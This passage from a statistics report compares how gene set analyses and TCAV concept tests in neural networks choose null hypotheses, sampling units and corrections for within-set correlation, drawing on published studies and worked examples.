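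Leaving out the known cell-division genes doesn't solve the problem, because 58% of all measured genes in these patients were correlated with the index, far more than are known as cell-division genes. Venet and colleagues stress that they have not shown that proliferation drives breast cancer. They add that a signature can be useful for prognosis even if its name is misleading.

### How well the result holds up

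Liu, Egan and Zacksenhaus (2013), in *A Tumor initiating cell-enriched prognostic signature for HER2+:ERα− breast cancer*, object that real signatures have a direction. Their own signature predicts that patients who match it will do worse, whereas Venet and colleagues counted an association either way. Liu and colleagues estimate that requiring a direction would halve the number of chance associations, and that requiring the signature to specify which genes go up and which go down would halve it again. The criticism is fair, but it doesn't make the self-contained test reliable, because halving 77% twice still leaves 19%, almost four times the 5% that the cut-off should allow.

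Their other main objection is that a real signature must predict survival in several cohorts (groups of patients), while a random one that happens to work in one cohort will fail elsewhere. They tested the social defeat signature in other patients and found hazard ratios of about 0.8, 1.2 and 1.1, compared with 2.4 in the original cohort. A hazard ratio is the death or relapse rate in one group of patients divided by the rate in another, so a ratio near 1 means little or no effect.

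However, Liu and colleagues retested only patients with HER2-positive tumours. Venet and colleagues note that proliferation predicts survival mostly in tumours with oestrogen receptors, many of which belong to other subtypes, so a signature that works through proliferation could well fail in Liu's patients. They had also rerun their main analyses in a second, mixed cohort, where 52% of the MSigDB sets were still associated with overall survival and only 29% of the published signatures beat the best 5% of random sets. Success in several cohorts rules out luck in the first one, but not a shared cause such as proliferation, which will be present in the next cohort as well.

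Liu and colleagues were defending their own signature, which did well in the competitive test, ranking 2nd, 12th and 2nd in comparisons with 1,000 random signatures. They recommend the same comparison for other signatures. The two groups therefore agree on the null hypothesis, though they disagree about how bleak the results are.

In a later reply, *Significant random signatures reveals new biomarker for breast cancer*, Saberi Ansar, Eslahchii and colleagues (2019) shuffled the patients' outcomes and found that 40 of 48 published signatures were still significant. This is a self-contained comparison, because shuffling outcomes shows what happens when *no* gene predicts survival. It doesn't address the objection from Venet and colleagues, who had already confirmed that most of the signatures predict survival but objected that random sets do too.

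*Limitations of Explainability for Established Prognostic Biomarkers of Prostate Cancer* rightly compares published signatures with random gene sets, but its criterion is weak. For each of 32 signatures, it found random sets that predicted progression about as well or better. Given enough random sets, a few will match almost any signature, so the share of sets that match is more informative.

One way to handle the dispute is to require both kinds of evidence. *Significance Analysis of Prognostic Signatures* (Beck, Knoblauch and colleagues, 2013) tested 5,320 gene sets on combined breast cancer data. Of these, 28% were associated with outcome at p < 0.05, and 14% did significantly better than random sets of similar size. Only 11% passed both tests and a third, which checked whether the set's individual genes tended to predict outcome.

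### Why GSEA's null doesn't match its score

GSEA's score is competitive, because genes outside the set lower the running sum. But its p-value comes from shuffling the diagnoses, which breaks their link with every gene, in the set or not. The null under test is therefore that *no gene* is associated with the diagnosis. Goeman and Bühlmann call GSEA a hybrid for this reason. They say its p-value is hard to interpret, and suspect that the mismatch between score and null also reduces the test's power.

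Suppose, as an extreme case, that none of a set's 100 genes have changed, but expression has risen in 5,000 of the 9,900 genes outside it. Those 5,000 genes fill the top of the ranked list and pull the running sum down to about −0.5 before it reaches the first gene in the set. Shuffled data would rarely produce a score this extreme, unless the set's genes were strongly correlated. The analyst would report the set as significant, although both the self-contained and the competitive nulls are true of it. The null that GSEA tests is false, but only because of genes outside the set.

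Efron and Tibshirani are less critical of GSEA. They argue that a good test should use both shuffled labels and random gene sets, and that GSEA partly does so because its score already involves the other genes. Their own method makes the comparison with random gene sets explicit by rescaling the shuffled scores to the average and spread of the real gene scores. In the breast cancer data, the real scores averaged 1.17 and the shuffled scores averaged 0.82. Their method is also a compromise, and they say it can fail in some constructed examples.

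### The same choice for concepts

Goeman and Bühlmann define a self-contained test as one that compares a set with a fixed standard that doesn't depend on anything outside the set. Kim and colleagues' test against 0.5 fits this definition. A comparison with random concepts is competitive, at least in form.

The strictest self-contained null for a concept is that moving along its direction never changes the class score. As the toy layer showed, this is false for almost every direction. Kim and colleagues test a weaker null, which allows the class score to change as long as the TCAV scores average 0.5. This null is probably also false for most collections of photos, whatever they show.

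To see why, suppose an analyst takes 50 random photos, calls them a concept, and trains 500 CAVs, each separating these photos from a fresh random batch of 50. For simplicity, let each CAV be the difference between the two groups' average activations, and let every zebra photo have the same gradient. The dot product of the gradient and a group's average activations gives that group a number, and the sensitivity is positive when the concept's number is higher than the random batch's. If the concept's number is higher than those of 80% of batches, its TCAV score will average about 0.8.

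The "concept" is itself a random batch, so it is equally likely to rank anywhere from lowest to highest, and its average score is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. About 90% of such concepts will average below 0.45 or above 0.55, which is enough for significance with 500 runs. The gradients of real zebra photos differ, which would pull the averages towards 0.5 but also make the scores vary less from run to run. The true figure could be well below 90%, but there is no reason to expect it to be near the 2.5% that the corrected cut-off is meant to allow. If so, a significant result for stripes, like the one for the laughter signature, does not show more effect than a random set would have.

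Comparing with random concepts ought to solve this, but the usual t-test compares *averages*, and the average random score is about 0.5 anyway. Suppose 30 runs for stripes average 0.7 with a standard deviation of 0.1, while 30 random concepts average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.3. Welch's test gives

$$t = \frac{0.7 - 0.5}{\sqrt{0.1^2/30 + 0.3^2/30}} \approx 3.5$$

and a p-value of about 0.001. Yet with that much spread, roughly half of the individual random concepts would score below 0.3 or above 0.7, at least as far from 0.5 as stripes. Adding more random concepts makes the p-value smaller still without making stripes any more unusual. As with GSEA, the comparison looks competitive but the null is something else, here nearly the same null as in the test against 0.5.

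Venet and colleagues avoided this by ranking each signature among random sets instead of comparing averages. To do the same for concepts, an analyst could treat, say, 1,000 random sets of photos exactly like the striped ones. The analyst would keep each set fixed, train it against the same batches, average its scores, and count how many sets have averages at least as far from 0.5 as that of stripes. In the simplified calculation, stripes would need an average below 0.025 or above 0.975 to be among the most extreme 5%.

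| Comparison | Null hypothesis | What a rejection supports |
|---|---|---|
| With 0.5 | The concept's score averages 0.5 | Moving towards these photos tends to shift the class score in a consistent direction |
| With the average random concept | The concept's average equals the random average, about 0.5 | Much the same |
| With each random concept, by rank | The concept's score is no more extreme than those of random sets | The direction is more consistent than for most arbitrary sets of photos |

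Even the last result would not show that stripes themselves are responsible. Striped photos may also contain more grass or fur than random ones, and either could explain the result, as proliferation did in breast cancer.

The result of a competitive test also depends on which sets are compared. If a model relies equally on stripes, manes and hooves, none of them will show a larger effect than the other two, just as none of Efron and Tibshirani's 50 sets stood out. All three might still show a larger effect than random photos.

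The choice of null matters less when there is little effect outside the set. Goeman and Bühlmann note that the two nulls coincide if no outside genes have changed. Tiwari and colleagues' experiment on Gemma came close to this, because deleting random features flipped hardly any answers. Comparison with the features that ranked high for the probe alone was a harder test.

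## What is resampled: people, genes or random images

A p-value is defined in terms of hypothetical repeats of a study, so its meaning depends on what would be newly sampled in each repeat. Statisticians call this the sampling unit, and it might be a person, a gene, a photo or a batch of random images.

Goeman and Bühlmann also criticize many gene set tests for using the wrong sampling unit. The usual t-test for TCAV scores has a similar fault, which can make it reject true null hypotheses far more often than its stated level allows.

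### New patients or new genes

Most medical studies draw a sample of people and take the same measurements from each. A repeat of the study would measure the same genes in new people. If the p-value is small, chance differences between people are an unlikely explanation for the result, so there is some reason to expect the same result in new patients.

The overlap test rests on a different model. It compares a set of 100 genes with 100 genes drawn at random. Goeman and Bühlmann point out that the genes are then the sample, and that the analyst records whether each gene belongs to the set and whether it is on the list of changed genes. Repeating the study would mean drawing new genes and measuring them in the same patients. A small p-value is therefore evidence that set membership and change are associated in these patients, but not that another group of patients would show the same pattern.

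The urn model also inflates the sample size. The muscle study compared 35 men but measured over 22,000 genes, so a test that samples genes treats the data as 22,000 observations. Goeman and Bühlmann argue that the extra power isn't real, because the test treats genes as independent draws even though the activity of genes with related functions tends to rise and fall together.

Goeman and Bühlmann trace one extreme claim to this model. The developers of iGA, a variant of the overlap test, wrote that it could produce meaningful results without any replication, for example from one pair of people. A small p-value from one pair would show that the genes in the set tend to differ between those two people, but would not show whether they differ in other pairs. Goeman and Bühlmann add that a single gene is a set of one, so the claim would also allow a test of one gene on one pair of people, which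 they call "against all common sense".

Even when people are sampled, if the instrument measures only one gene from an annotated category, a significant result for that gene is not evidence about the category's other genes. Goeman and Bühlmann still prefer to sample people, because biologists repeat an experiment with new subjects and will interpret the p-value with that kind of repetition in mind.

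They show how to adapt the overlap test. The analyst shuffles the diagnoses, recalculates every gene's p-value, takes as many top genes as in the real data, and counts how many belong to the set. The set's p-value is the share of shuffles with a larger overlap than the real one. The null hypothesis becomes that no gene has changed, as in GSEA. The method also assumes the people are independent draws from one population, so it doesn't suit time series or data with covariates such as age.

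### What stays the same between TCAV runs

Only the random images change between runs, both in Kim and colleagues' test and in Nicolson and colleagues' version. The striped photos, the zebra photos and the network stay the same. The equivalent in the muscle study would be to compare the same 18 diabetic men with 500 new groups of healthy men. That would estimate very precisely how those 18 men differ from healthy men, but it would reveal little about other diabetic men.

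Because another run costs only computing time, an analyst can easily make a tiny difference from 0.5 significant. Suppose the scores for stripes average 0.52, with a standard deviation of 0.10:

$$t_{10} = \frac{0.52 - 0.5}{0.10/\sqrt{10}} \approx 0.6 \qquad\qquad t_{500} = \frac{0.52 - 0.5}{0.10/\sqrt{500}} \approx 4.5$$

The p-value is about 0.54 after 10 runs and about 0.00001 after 500, although the stripes are no more important to the network than before. The second result is correct, but only in a narrow sense that hardly anyone cares about. For these striped photos, these zebra photos and this network, the average over endless random batches is probably not exactly 0.5.

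A score of 0.52 might fall to 0.5 or below with different zebra photos. With 100 photos, a score near 0.5 has a standard error of about $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5/100} = 0.05$ from the choice of photos alone, if their sensitivities are independent. The t-test does not account for this error because every run uses the same 100 photos.

Some researchers also vary the concept examples. *Scale-Preserving Automatic Concept Extraction (SPACE)* (2023) describes a version of the test in which each run compares a sample of concept patches, cut from images, with a sample of random ones. This helps more when the pool of examples is larger. If each run draws 50 photos from a pool of 60, any two runs share at least 40 photos. With a pool of 5,000, they usually share one or none.

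### How often a meaningless concept passes

By the previous section's estimate, about 90% of random sets of photos would pass the test with 500 runs if every zebra photo had the same gradient. The gradients are the same in the last layer of a network, where the class score is a weighted sum of the activations. A short calculation done for this report gives the exact pass rate in that layer for any number of runs.

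As before, the "concept" is a fixed set of 50 random photos, each run uses a fresh random batch of 50, and the CAV is the difference between the two groups' average activations. If $g$ is the gradient, every zebra photo has the same sensitivity in run $j$:

$$S_j = g \cdot \bar{a}_{\text{concept}} - g \cdot \bar{a}_{\text{random},j} = c - r_j$$

Scaling the CAV to length 1 doesn't change the sign, so the TCAV score is 1 if $c$ is greater than $r_j$ and 0 otherwise.

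Suppose also that all the activations come from the same Gaussian distribution. With 30 runs, $c$ and the 30 values of $r_j$ are then 31 independent draws from one Gaussian distribution. $c$ is equally likely to have any rank among them, so the number of runs with a score of 1 is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 30.

The t-test with 30 runs rejects the null hypothesis when $t$ is beyond ±2.045. If 9 runs score 1, the mean is 0.3, the standard deviation is 0.466 and $t$ is −2.35, which is significant. With 10 runs, $t$ is −1.90, which is not significant. The test therefore rejects for counts of 0 to 9 and 21 to 30, if we count 0 and 30 as rejections even though their standard deviation is zero. That is 20 of the 31 equally likely counts, or about 65%.

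| Runs | Counts that lead to rejection | False-positive rate | Rate if the runs were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 of 11 | 36% | 2% |
| 30 | 20 of 31 | 65% | 4% |
| 100 | 82 of 101 | 81% | 6% |
| 500 | 458 of 501 | 91% | 5% |

If each run were an independent toss of a fair coin, as in the last column, the test would work about as intended. But the runs share a concept set, so their scores are correlated. Two runs both score 1 when $c$ is the highest of three draws, which has a probability of 1/3, compared with 1/4 for two independent coins. With 500 runs, the standard error used in the t-test is at most 0.022, but the mean score would have a standard deviation of 0.29 if the analyst repeated all 500 runs with a new concept set each time.

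Kim and colleagues expect a meaningful concept to give consistent scores across runs. It may well do so, but most meaningless concepts will too if their photos stay the same.

Comparing the scores with those of 30 random concepts helps only a little. Under the same assumptions, and with fresh photos for every random concept, Welch's t-test rejects the null hypothesis for just over half of meaningless concepts at a cut-off of 0.05, and for about 40% at Nicolson and colleagues' stricter cut-off of 0.01.

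### Earlier layers

In earlier layers, the gradient differs from photo to photo, so scores can fall between 0 and 1. The average scores of meaningless concepts then tend to be closer to 0.5. But scores also vary less from run to run, and the t-test depends on how the spread of the averages compares with the variation between runs.

With the other assumptions unchanged, the correlation between the scores of two runs that share a concept set is

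$$\frac{\sum_{i,k} \arcsin(\rho_{ik}/2)}{\sum_{i,k} \arcsin(\rho_{ik})}$$

The sums cover all pairs of zebra photos, including each photo paired with itself, and $\rho_{ik}$ is the correlation between the sensitivities of photos $i$ and $k$ when both the concept set and the random batch are new. For any positive $\rho$, the ratio of the two arcsines lies between 1/3 and 1/2. So if no pair has a negative correlation, the correlation between runs also lies in that range, however much the gradients differ. If the scores are roughly normal, the false-positive rate is then 61% to 72% with 30 runs and 90% to 93% with 500.

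The rate could be lower if many zebra photos have gradients that oppose each other. These percentages may also be inaccurate for a real network, because real activations are not Gaussian and most analysts get their CAVs from trained classifiers instead of averages. The direction of the error is much more certain, because enough runs will make any concept set significant unless its long-run average is exactly 0.5.

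### False positives for sharks and aprons

In *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021) tested concepts that seemed irrelevant to a class, using textures for photos of great white sharks and colours for photos of aprons. They ran the tests on GoogLeNet, one of the networks in Kim and colleagues' experiments. TCAV with its t-test found all of these concepts significant at every layer they tried. Pfau and colleagues explain that the t-test underestimates how much the scores of meaningless directions vary, and that those scores aren't normally distributed.

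They propose a permutation test instead. The analyst first trains a classifier to separate the examples of one concept from those of the other concepts, such as stripes from dots and zigzags, and records the score $T$. The next step is to shuffle the labels of all these examples, train a new classifier and record its score, and to do this up to 500 times:

$$p = \frac{\text{number of shuffles with } |T_{\text{shuffled}} - 0.5| \ge |T - 0.5|}{\text{number of shuffles}}$$

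Each shuffle produces a new "concept" set, which the t-test never does. If the real labels are meaningless, the real score is equivalent to a shuffled score and has about a 5% chance of being among the most extreme 5%.

Pfau and colleagues also change how they measure sensitivity. Instead of the gradient, they use the change in the class probability after a step of a fixed size along the CAV. To separate the two changes, they tried both measures with three tests on the shark photos. These are the shares of results that were significant before any correction for multiple testing:

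| Test | TCAV's gradient measure | Fixed-size step |
|---|---|---|
| t-test | 100% | 93% |
| Comparison with random vectors | 80% | 40% |
| Permutation test | 60% | 13% |

The choice of test clearly matters, though the permutation test alone didn't bring TCAV's rate anywhere near 5%. The percentages are also rough. Pfau and colleagues name three textures and used five layers, which would make 15 tests, so 13% would be two of them. The positive results may not be false, either. Pfau and colleagues chose pairs that looked unrelated, but they acknowledge that they don't know whether the network uses texture to recognise sharks. It might, since smooth skin and rippling water are textures.

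The permutation test also cannot find a concept significant in a linear last layer, where every direction scores exactly 0 or 1. Every shuffled score is then as far from 0.5 as the real one, so the p-value is always 1. Pfau and colleagues saw scores become more extreme in later layers, which they attribute to the rest of the network becoming closer to linear.

### More random images or more runs

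An analyst with 2,000 random images could use them all for one CAV or divide them among 40 runs of 50. Wenkmann and Garreau (2026) study this choice in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*. They keep the concept examples fixed and increase the number of random examples, $N$. They prove that, under mild conditions, the variance of a CAV from logistic regression falls in proportion to $1/N$. Their experiments with images, tables, text and combined image-and-text models were consistent with this result.

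In most of their experiments, however, the variance of the TCAV score stopped falling as $N$ grew. They attribute this largely to inputs whose sensitivity is zero or close to it. Suppose a zebra photo has a true sensitivity of 0.01, and the estimate has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{N}$. With 100 random images, the estimate is positive 54% of the time, and with 10,000 it is positive 84% of the time. If the true sensitivity is exactly zero, the estimate is equally likely to be positive or negative however many images the analyst uses.

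Wenkmann and Garreau recommend averaging many modest-sized runs to get a stable TCAV score, because the variance of an average over $s$ independent runs falls as $1/s$. To get a stable CAV, for example to steer a model's behaviour, they recommend putting the images into fewer, larger batches.

This advice helps make the score reproducible for the same concept photos, but it doesn't make the t-test more trustworthy, because the runs are independent only if the concept photos are treated as fixed. In the last-layer example, increasing the number of runs from 30 to 500 made the average score more stable but raised the false-positive rate from 65% to 91%.

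Larger random batches don't remove the uncertainty about the concept photos either. Schnoor and colleagues treat both groups of photos as random draws. For a CAV that is a difference of averages, they show that the covariance matrix is

$$\operatorname{Cov}(v) = \frac{\Sigma_C}{n_C} + \frac{\Sigma_R}{n_R}$$

where $\Sigma_C$ and $\Sigma_R$ are the covariance matrices of the concept and random activations, and $n_C$ and $n_R$ are the numbers of photos. Suppose both groups have a variance of 1 along some direction. With 50 photos in each, the CAV's variance along it is 0.04. Raising the number of random photos to 5,000 only brings it down to 0.0202, since the 50 concept photos contribute 0.02 on their own.

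Schnoor and colleagues disagree with the advice to split the random images among several runs. They recommend training one CAV on all the data and smoothing the score with their α-TCAV. For a whole class, they choose the steepness $\alpha$ of the curve $\Phi$ separately for each photo:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \Phi\!\left(\kappa\,\frac{S_i}{\tau_i}\right)$$

Here $m$ is the number of class photos, $S_i$ is the sensitivity of photo $i$, and $\tau_i$ is the standard deviation of that sensitivity when the CAV is estimated from new samples. With $\kappa = 1$, a sensitivity of 0.1 counts as 0.98 if $\tau_i$ is 0.05, but as 0.60 if $\tau_i$ is 0.4. Under a Gaussian model with no prior preference for either sign, these values are the probabilities that the true sensitivity is positive. With $\kappa = 1/\sqrt{s-1}$, the expected score is the same as from averaging $s$ runs, and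 its variance is no larger. For a photo whose true sensitivity is zero, the variance is about a third lower.

For a difference-of-averages CAV, $S_i$ is the difference between two averages, and $\tau_i^2$ is the sum of each group's variance divided by its number of photos. $S_i/\tau_i$ is therefore Welch's t statistic, with photos as the observations instead of runs, so rerunning the analysis can't inflate it. In the last-layer example, where every zebra photo has the same gradient, the score with $\kappa = 1$ would be spread evenly between 0 and 1 for meaningless concepts. It would fall below 0.025 or above 0.975 about 5% of the time.

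Schnoor and colleagues tested their method on CUB-200-2011, a dataset of bird photos, using ten attributes as concepts, ten bird classes and 250 redraws of the CAV per setting. The ordinary TCAV score varied most, while the version meant to match the average of several runs varied least and stayed close to that average. The order of the concepts hardly changed, so smoothing adds little for a researcher who only wants to rank clearly different concepts.

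Smoothing can't fix another problem in the experiment. Some attributes are more common in certain species, so a CAV trained on all the photos may partly represent the species. When Schnoor and colleagues compared photos only within each species and averaged the results into a species-balanced direction, the share of photos with a positive sensitivity often changed considerably. For some smoothed scores, the error measured against this direction rose slightly with more data, because less noise made the difference between the two directions easier to see.

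### Ranking the concept among random sets

The simplest repair for the significance test is to make the concept set the sampling unit, by ranking the concept among many fixed random sets as the previous section described. The p-value is then

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random sets at least as extreme as the concept}}{1 + \text{number of random sets}}$$

where "extreme" refers to the distance of a set's average score from 0.5. If 12 of 1,000 random sets are at least as extreme as stripes, the p-value is 13/1,001, or about 0.013.

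Under the null hypothesis, the concept is just another random set, so the added 1s count it as one. If that hypothesis is true, the concept is equally likely to hold any of the 1,001 ranks, and p will be 0.05 or lower at most 5% of the time. This holds for any layer, any kind of CAV and any distribution of activations. Without the 1s, a concept more extreme than every random set would get a p-value of zero, which no finite number of comparisons can justify. With them, a p-value of 0.05 requires at least 19 random sets.

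More computing no longer produces significance by itself. Extra batches make each set's average more precise, and extra random sets make the p-value more precise. If about 20% of random sets have averages as extreme as the one for stripes, the p-value stays near 0.2 however many batches or random sets the analyst adds.

In the last layer, 30 batches are too few. About one random set in 31 will rank above all 30 batches and about one in 31 will rank below them all, so around 6.5% of random sets will have the most extreme score possible. Even a very strong concept would then typically get a p-value of about 0.065. With 100 batches, the lowest typical p-value falls to about 0.02.

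Scoring 1,001 sets against 100 batches takes 100,100 CAVs. That would be a lot of classifiers to train, but computing the CAVs is easy if each is a difference of averages. The analyst computes 1,101 averages, one per set and one per batch, and takes the dot product of each with the gradient for every zebra photo. Each sensitivity is then the difference between two of these stored numbers, up to a positive scaling that doesn't affect its sign.

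A more serious limitation is that a set of striped photos may differ from random sets simply because its photos have something in common. Suppose that in the last layer, whatever the striped photos share moves their value of $c$ by 0.3 of the standard deviation of single photos. The averages of random sets of 50 have a standard deviation of only $1/\sqrt{50} \approx 0.14$ on the same scale, so the striped set is about 2.1 standard deviations from the middle, more extreme than about 97% of random sets. Fifty photos of teapots might be just as extreme. Testing whether stripes matter more than teapots therefore requires comparison sets that each have a theme.

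### Matching the repetition to the claim

No single choice of sampling unit suits every claim about a concept.

| Claim | What to draw afresh |
|---|---|
| The score for these striped photos doesn't depend on one unlucky random batch | Random images |
| The result is about stripes, not about these 50 photos | Photos of stripes |
| The result applies to zebra photos in general | Zebra photos |
| Networks trained in this way respond to stripes | The network, by retraining it |

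The published t-test addresses only the first claim. To test the second, an analyst with 300 photos of stripes could divide them into ten separate sets of 30, give each set its own random batches, and average the scores within each set. A t-test on the ten averages would have a sample size of ten, whether each average came from 5 runs or 500. That is a small sample, but its size matches the number of times the analyst sampled the concept.

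In *Can We Trust Concept-Based ECG Explanations?*, Jennah, Indjaren and colleagues (2026) tested a network that detects atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in ten-second windows from 84 day-long recordings. They trained 200 CAVs per concept, each on a fresh sample of windows. Thousands of windows can come from the same person, so a claim about new patients would require resampling whole recordings.

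Jennah and colleagues warn that their 200 CAVs can't replace retraining the network. They tested three concepts at three depths and repeated the analysis on four retrained copies. In four of the nine cases, at least one copy gave a significant result in the opposite direction to the original. They count three cases as replicated, but one wasn't significant in the original network, so only two meet their criterion.

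Whether testing one trained network is enough depends on the claim. A hospital that uses a particular network needs to know what that network responds to, even if a retrained copy would behave differently. A researcher who writes that networks detect atrial fibrillation from irregular timing is making a claim about many networks, so the sample size is the number of networks tested.

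## Set size and correlation within a set

A hundred genes that rise and fall together carry less information than a hundred unrelated ones, as do 50 photos of the same subject compared with 50 unrelated photos. A test that ignores this correlation gives p-values that are too small, and when the test uses an average over the set, the error grows with the size of the set.

### How correlation inflates the variance

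Many set scores are averages. Suppose each of the $m$ genes in a set has a score $z_i$ with variance $\sigma^2$, and every pair of scores has the correlation $\rho$. The variance of their sum is the total of $m$ variances, each equal to $\sigma^2$, and $m(m-1)$ covariances, each equal to $\rho\sigma^2$. Dividing by $m^2$ gives the variance of the average:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar z) = \frac{m\sigma^2 + m(m-1)\rho\sigma^2}{m^2} = \frac{\sigma^2}{m}\,\bigl[1 + (m-1)\rho\bigr]$$

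The factor in square brackets is the variance inflation, which is 1 when the genes are uncorrelated. If $\rho$ is positive, the variance never falls below $\rho\sigma^2$, however large the set. Dividing $m$ by the inflation factor gives the number of independent genes that would be equally informative, which can't exceed $1/\rho$.

For $\rho = 0.05$, the formula gives these values:

| Set size | Inflation factor | Equivalent independent genes | False positives at a nominal 5% |
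|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.95 | 10.3 | 16% |
| 50 | 3.45 | 14.5 | 29% |
| 100 | 5.95 | 16.8 | 42% |
| 500 | 25.95 | 19.3 | 70% |

The last column applies when the scores are normally distributed and an analyst treats them as independent, using a standard error of $\sigma/\sqrt{m}$. For 100 genes, that standard error is too small by a factor of $\sqrt{5.95} \approx 2.4$.

Wu and Smyth (2012), in *Camera*, found a similar result in a simulation. They simulated two groups of four samples with no true difference between them. In these data, 100 genes had a correlation of 0.05 with one another and the other 9,900 were uncorrelated. At a nominal level of 5%, four existing competitive tests rejected the null hypothesis in 37% to 42% of the simulations.

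Genes within real gene sets are often correlated. In breast tumours, Wu and Smyth found a positive average correlation in 96% of more than 3,000 sets from MSigDB. Even in sorted cells from genetically identical mice, nearly half the sets had an inflation factor significantly above 1. *Reduced Detection of Human Orphan Gene Transcripts in Disease Tissue* (2026) reports an extreme case, a set of 1,538 RNA transcripts with an estimated correlation of 0.185. The inflation factor is 285, so the set is equivalent to only 5.4 independent transcripts, although according to the paper this correlation may be an overestimate.

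### The overlap test under correlation

The overlap test counts changed genes instead of averaging scores, and correlation affects it differently. Goeman and Bühlmann simulated 20 people in two groups of ten, with 10,000 genes in sets of 100. Genes had a correlation of $\rho$ within a set and none between sets, and no gene truly differed between the groups. They tested each gene at a cut-off of 0.05, then ran the overlap test on 500,000 sets for each value of $\rho$.

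| Correlation | Sets rejected at a nominal 5% | Sets rejected at a nominal 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2% | 0.06% |
| 0.1 | 3.3% | 0.06% |
| 0.3 | 5.8% | 0.7% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 4.9% |

At a correlation of 0.5, the stricter test rejects 49 times as many sets as it should, while the looser one rejects 2.4 times as many. This is a problem for researchers who test thousands of sets, because they need strict cut-offs.

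Weak correlation has little effect on the number of genes that pass the cut-off, because the gene-level tests are two-sided. If correlated genes all shift slightly upwards by chance, their average moves, but few extra genes pass. For small $\rho$, the correlation between two genes' pass-or-fail results is only about $0.55\rho^2$. At $\rho = 0.05$ this is 0.0014, which raises the variance of the count for 100 genes by 14%. The same $\rho$ raises the variance of their average by 495%.

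Error rates can be much higher on real data than in the simulation. Gatti, Barry and colleagues (*Heading Down the Wrong Pathway*, 2010) shuffled the sample labels in each of 202 public datasets 10,000 times, so that any significant gene set was a false positive. They applied a version of the overlap test with a Bonferroni correction, which should have produced one or more significant sets in at most 5% of shuffles. It often did so in over 50%, and sometimes in over 80%. When they calculated p-values from shuffled labels instead, the error rate was correct.

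The sets that most often passed in shuffled data also tended to pass in the real data. A tightly correlated set can therefore pass in study after study and look like a replicated finding.

### When correlation is the finding

Newton, Quintana and colleagues (2007) defend the comparison with random sets in *Random-set methods identify distinct aspects of the enrichment signal in gene-set analysis*. They argue that the correlation within a set is "precisely the dependence that we aim to detect". If the genes in a pathway respond together to a disease, they will cluster near the top of the ranked list, which is what the researcher hopes to find.

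One study of tumours from 31 patients with a cancer of the upper throat ranked human genes by how much less active they were when a viral gene was more active. One set, of genes that help to display fragments of a cell's own proteins to the immune system, had an extreme average rank compared with random sets of the same size, with p below $10^{-10}$. Shuffling the patients instead gave a p-value of 0.02 for the same average rank. The first p-value describes how unusual the set is in these 31 patients, while the second allows for the possibility that its genes moved up or down the ranking together by chance in this sample.

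Gatti and colleagues' data weaken Newton's argument. They found that the average correlation within a set was similar across experiments on different tissues and diseases, so it is largely a property of the set and provides little evidence about any one disease. Some of the correlation may not be biological. Newton and colleagues' set had 48 measurements of only 12 genes, and when they reduced these to one value per gene, the z-score for the set's average association fell from 7.7 to 4.8.

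### Correcting for correlation

Wu and Smyth's method, CAMERA, keeps the competitive null hypothesis but estimates the inflation from the data:

1. Fit a model to each gene's expression that includes the difference between the groups, and keep the residuals, which are the variation that the model leaves unexplained. Genes that share a real treatment effect then don't count as correlated for that reason.
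2. Rescale each gene's residuals to the same variance and compute the average correlation $\bar\rho$ between pairs of genes in the set.
3. Compute the inflation factor, $\text{VIF} = 1 + (m-1)\bar\rho$.
4. Compare the set's average score with the average outside it, using the inflated variance.

*A comparative study of topology-based pathway enrichment analysis methods* gives the test statistic, which for $G$ genes in total is equivalent to

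$$t = \frac{\bar z_{\text{set}} - \bar z_{\text{outside}}}{s\,\sqrt{\dfrac{\text{VIF}}{m} + \dfrac{1}{G-m}}}$$

where $s$ is the pooled standard deviation of the scores. Suppose a set of 100 genes out of 10,000 averages 0.3 higher than the rest, with $s = 1$. Without the correction, $t$ is about 3.0 and p is about 0.003 in a large study. With a correlation of 0.05, $t$ falls to 1.2 and p rises to about 0.22.

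In Wu and Smyth's simulation, CAMERA rejected just under 5% of true null hypotheses. It also works in small studies where shuffling the samples doesn't. For example, there are only 70 ways to divide eight samples into two groups of four, so shuffling them can't produce a very small p-value.

The correction reduces power somewhat. *Recurrent functional misinterpretation of RNA-seq data caused by sample-specific gene length bias* applied CAMERA to seven datasets in which an earlier method had found one true and one false gene set. CAMERA removed the false set every time but missed the true one in two datasets. *Quantitative set analysis for gene expression* objects that CAMERA assumes equal variances across the genes in a set, an assumption that many real pathways violate.

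By default, current versions of the software fix the correlation at 0.01 for every set instead of estimating it. This ranks tightly co-regulated sets higher but gives up strict control of false positives. For a set of 500 genes, a correlation of 0.01 gives an inflation factor of 6, compared with 26 for 0.05. *Dietary Responses in the Diabetic Brain* (2026) ran its three diabetes datasets with both values and with estimated correlations, a sensible check on how much the choice matters.

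Efron and Tibshirani account for correlation between genes by shuffling people, which keeps each person's genes together. In a dataset on the cancer gene p53, they divided the spread of each set's average under shuffling by the spread expected for random sets. The median ratio was 1.08 over all 395 sets but 1.50 for sets of at least 50 genes, which corresponds to a variance 2.25 times as large.

They also rescale the scores, a step called restandardization. The analyst subtracts the average gene score from the set's score and divides by the standard deviation of the gene scores. Each shuffled set score gets the same treatment, but with the average and standard deviation of the *shuffled* gene scores. The p-value is the share of shuffled results above the real one:

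$$p = \text{share of shuffles with } \frac{S^* - \text{mean}^*}{\text{sd}^*} > \frac{S - \text{mean}}{\text{sd}}$$

In their breast cancer data, the real gene scores had a mean of 1.17 and a standard deviation of 0.82, while the shuffled ones had a mean of 0.82 and a standard deviation of 0.60. Subtracting each group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation turns both a real set score of 1.50 and a shuffled score of 1.06 into 0.40. Every shuffled score above 1.06 therefore counts against the set, whereas plain shuffling counts only those above 1.50.

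The revised version of GSEA also corrects a set's score by dividing it by the average of that set's own shuffled scores with the same sign. The result is called the normalised enrichment score. Suppose a set of 15 genes scores 0.60 and averages 0.40 in the shuffles, while a set of 200 scores 0.45 and averages 0.25. The normalised scores are 1.5 and 1.8, so the larger set ranks higher. A tightly correlated set usually has more extreme shuffled scores, so it also gets a larger divisor.

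A simpler approach is to compare a set only with random sets of the same size. Yao's *A best-match approach for gene set analyses in embedding spaces* does this for genes represented as points in a space, where the similarity score between two sets depends on how many genes each contains. Matching removes the effect of size, but the random sets still lack the correlation among genes in the real set.

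### Whether larger sets should score higher

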